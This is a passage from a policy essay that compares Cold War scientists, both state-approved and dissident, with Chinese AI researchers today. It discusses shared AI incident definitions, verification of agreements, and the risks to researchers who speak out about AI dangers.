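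The two recommendations conflict on verification, which is a technical subject, but agree on protocols and incidents. The best place to start looks like a shared definition of an AI incident, which the new channel between the two governments still lacks. Bucknall and colleagues suggest one as a foundation for national reporting systems. Verification should follow soon, despite RAND's caution, because without it neither country could check the other's compliance with an agreement, as the Americans could not under the Biological Weapons Convention.

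### Approved scientists and dissidents

Foreigners have often felt they had to choose between approved scientists and dissidents, as they did during the boycott after Sakharov's exile. Evangelista lists human rights among the issues that can hinder cooperation on weapons. An approved scientist who defends a dissident may lose permission to travel and then be unable to help either side.

Scientists who worked with state approval and those who acted without it often helped each other, sometimes unintentionally. Velikhov argued against Sakharov at the 1987 Moscow forum, but his own group's advice had already made Sakharov's proposal easier for Gorbachev to accept. Pasechnik's defection exposed what three years of approved talks on biological weapons had missed. After Zhang released the genome without permission, scientists at three state laboratories could safely release it too.

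Approved scientists are more useful than dissidents or defectors when the government might accept an argument and needs someone it trusts to explain it. They are of little use when the government has decided to hide something. Dissidents and defectors can reveal it, but they usually get only one chance, and foreigners have to judge whether to believe them. Foreign scientists can work with both groups, as long as they do not ask an approved scientist to carry a dissident's message.

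No Chinese AI researcher has become known abroad for taking on a role like Sakharov's, and one who tried would have less protection than he did. Sakharov's work on the hydrogen bomb shielded him for years. China's best AI engineers are also valuable to the state, but so far it has responded by restricting their travel and sometimes their families' travel. Their employers can dismiss them, and their knowledge of frontier models goes out of date in months.

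Chinese scientists can also say that AI is dangerous without being dissidents. Sakharov had to defy the Soviet leadership to publish his views on nuclear war and missile defence, but Andrew Yao could tell a state-backed conference in China that AI might eliminate humanity, and the country's internet regulator now warns about loss of control. It would be riskier to say that a particular company had hidden an incident, or that the party's own use of AI was the danger. Human rights groups would take up the second claim at once, and Beijing would then find it easy to dismiss the critic as a political enemy.

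A Dutch correspondent spent hours on the telephone getting Sakharov's essay out of Moscow. A Chinese researcher could send an essay abroad in a second, but foreign readers already hear warnings about AI every week, from people as famous as Geoffrey Hinton. They would pay attention to inside facts, but disclosing those carries the greatest legal risk. Reaching Chinese readers would be harder, though not hopeless. In 2024, for example, an outcry on Chinese social media helped Zhang's team get back into its laboratory, at least for a while.

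Foreign scientists would also have less power to help than they had in 1980, when they could threaten to withhold contact that Soviet colleagues badly wanted and could hardly get elsewhere. When the NeurIPS conference tried to apply American sanctions in 2026, the Chinese threatened to leave and the organisers backed down. American officials might also quote a Chinese critic to justify tighter chip controls, and in China that would make the critic look like a tool of Washington.
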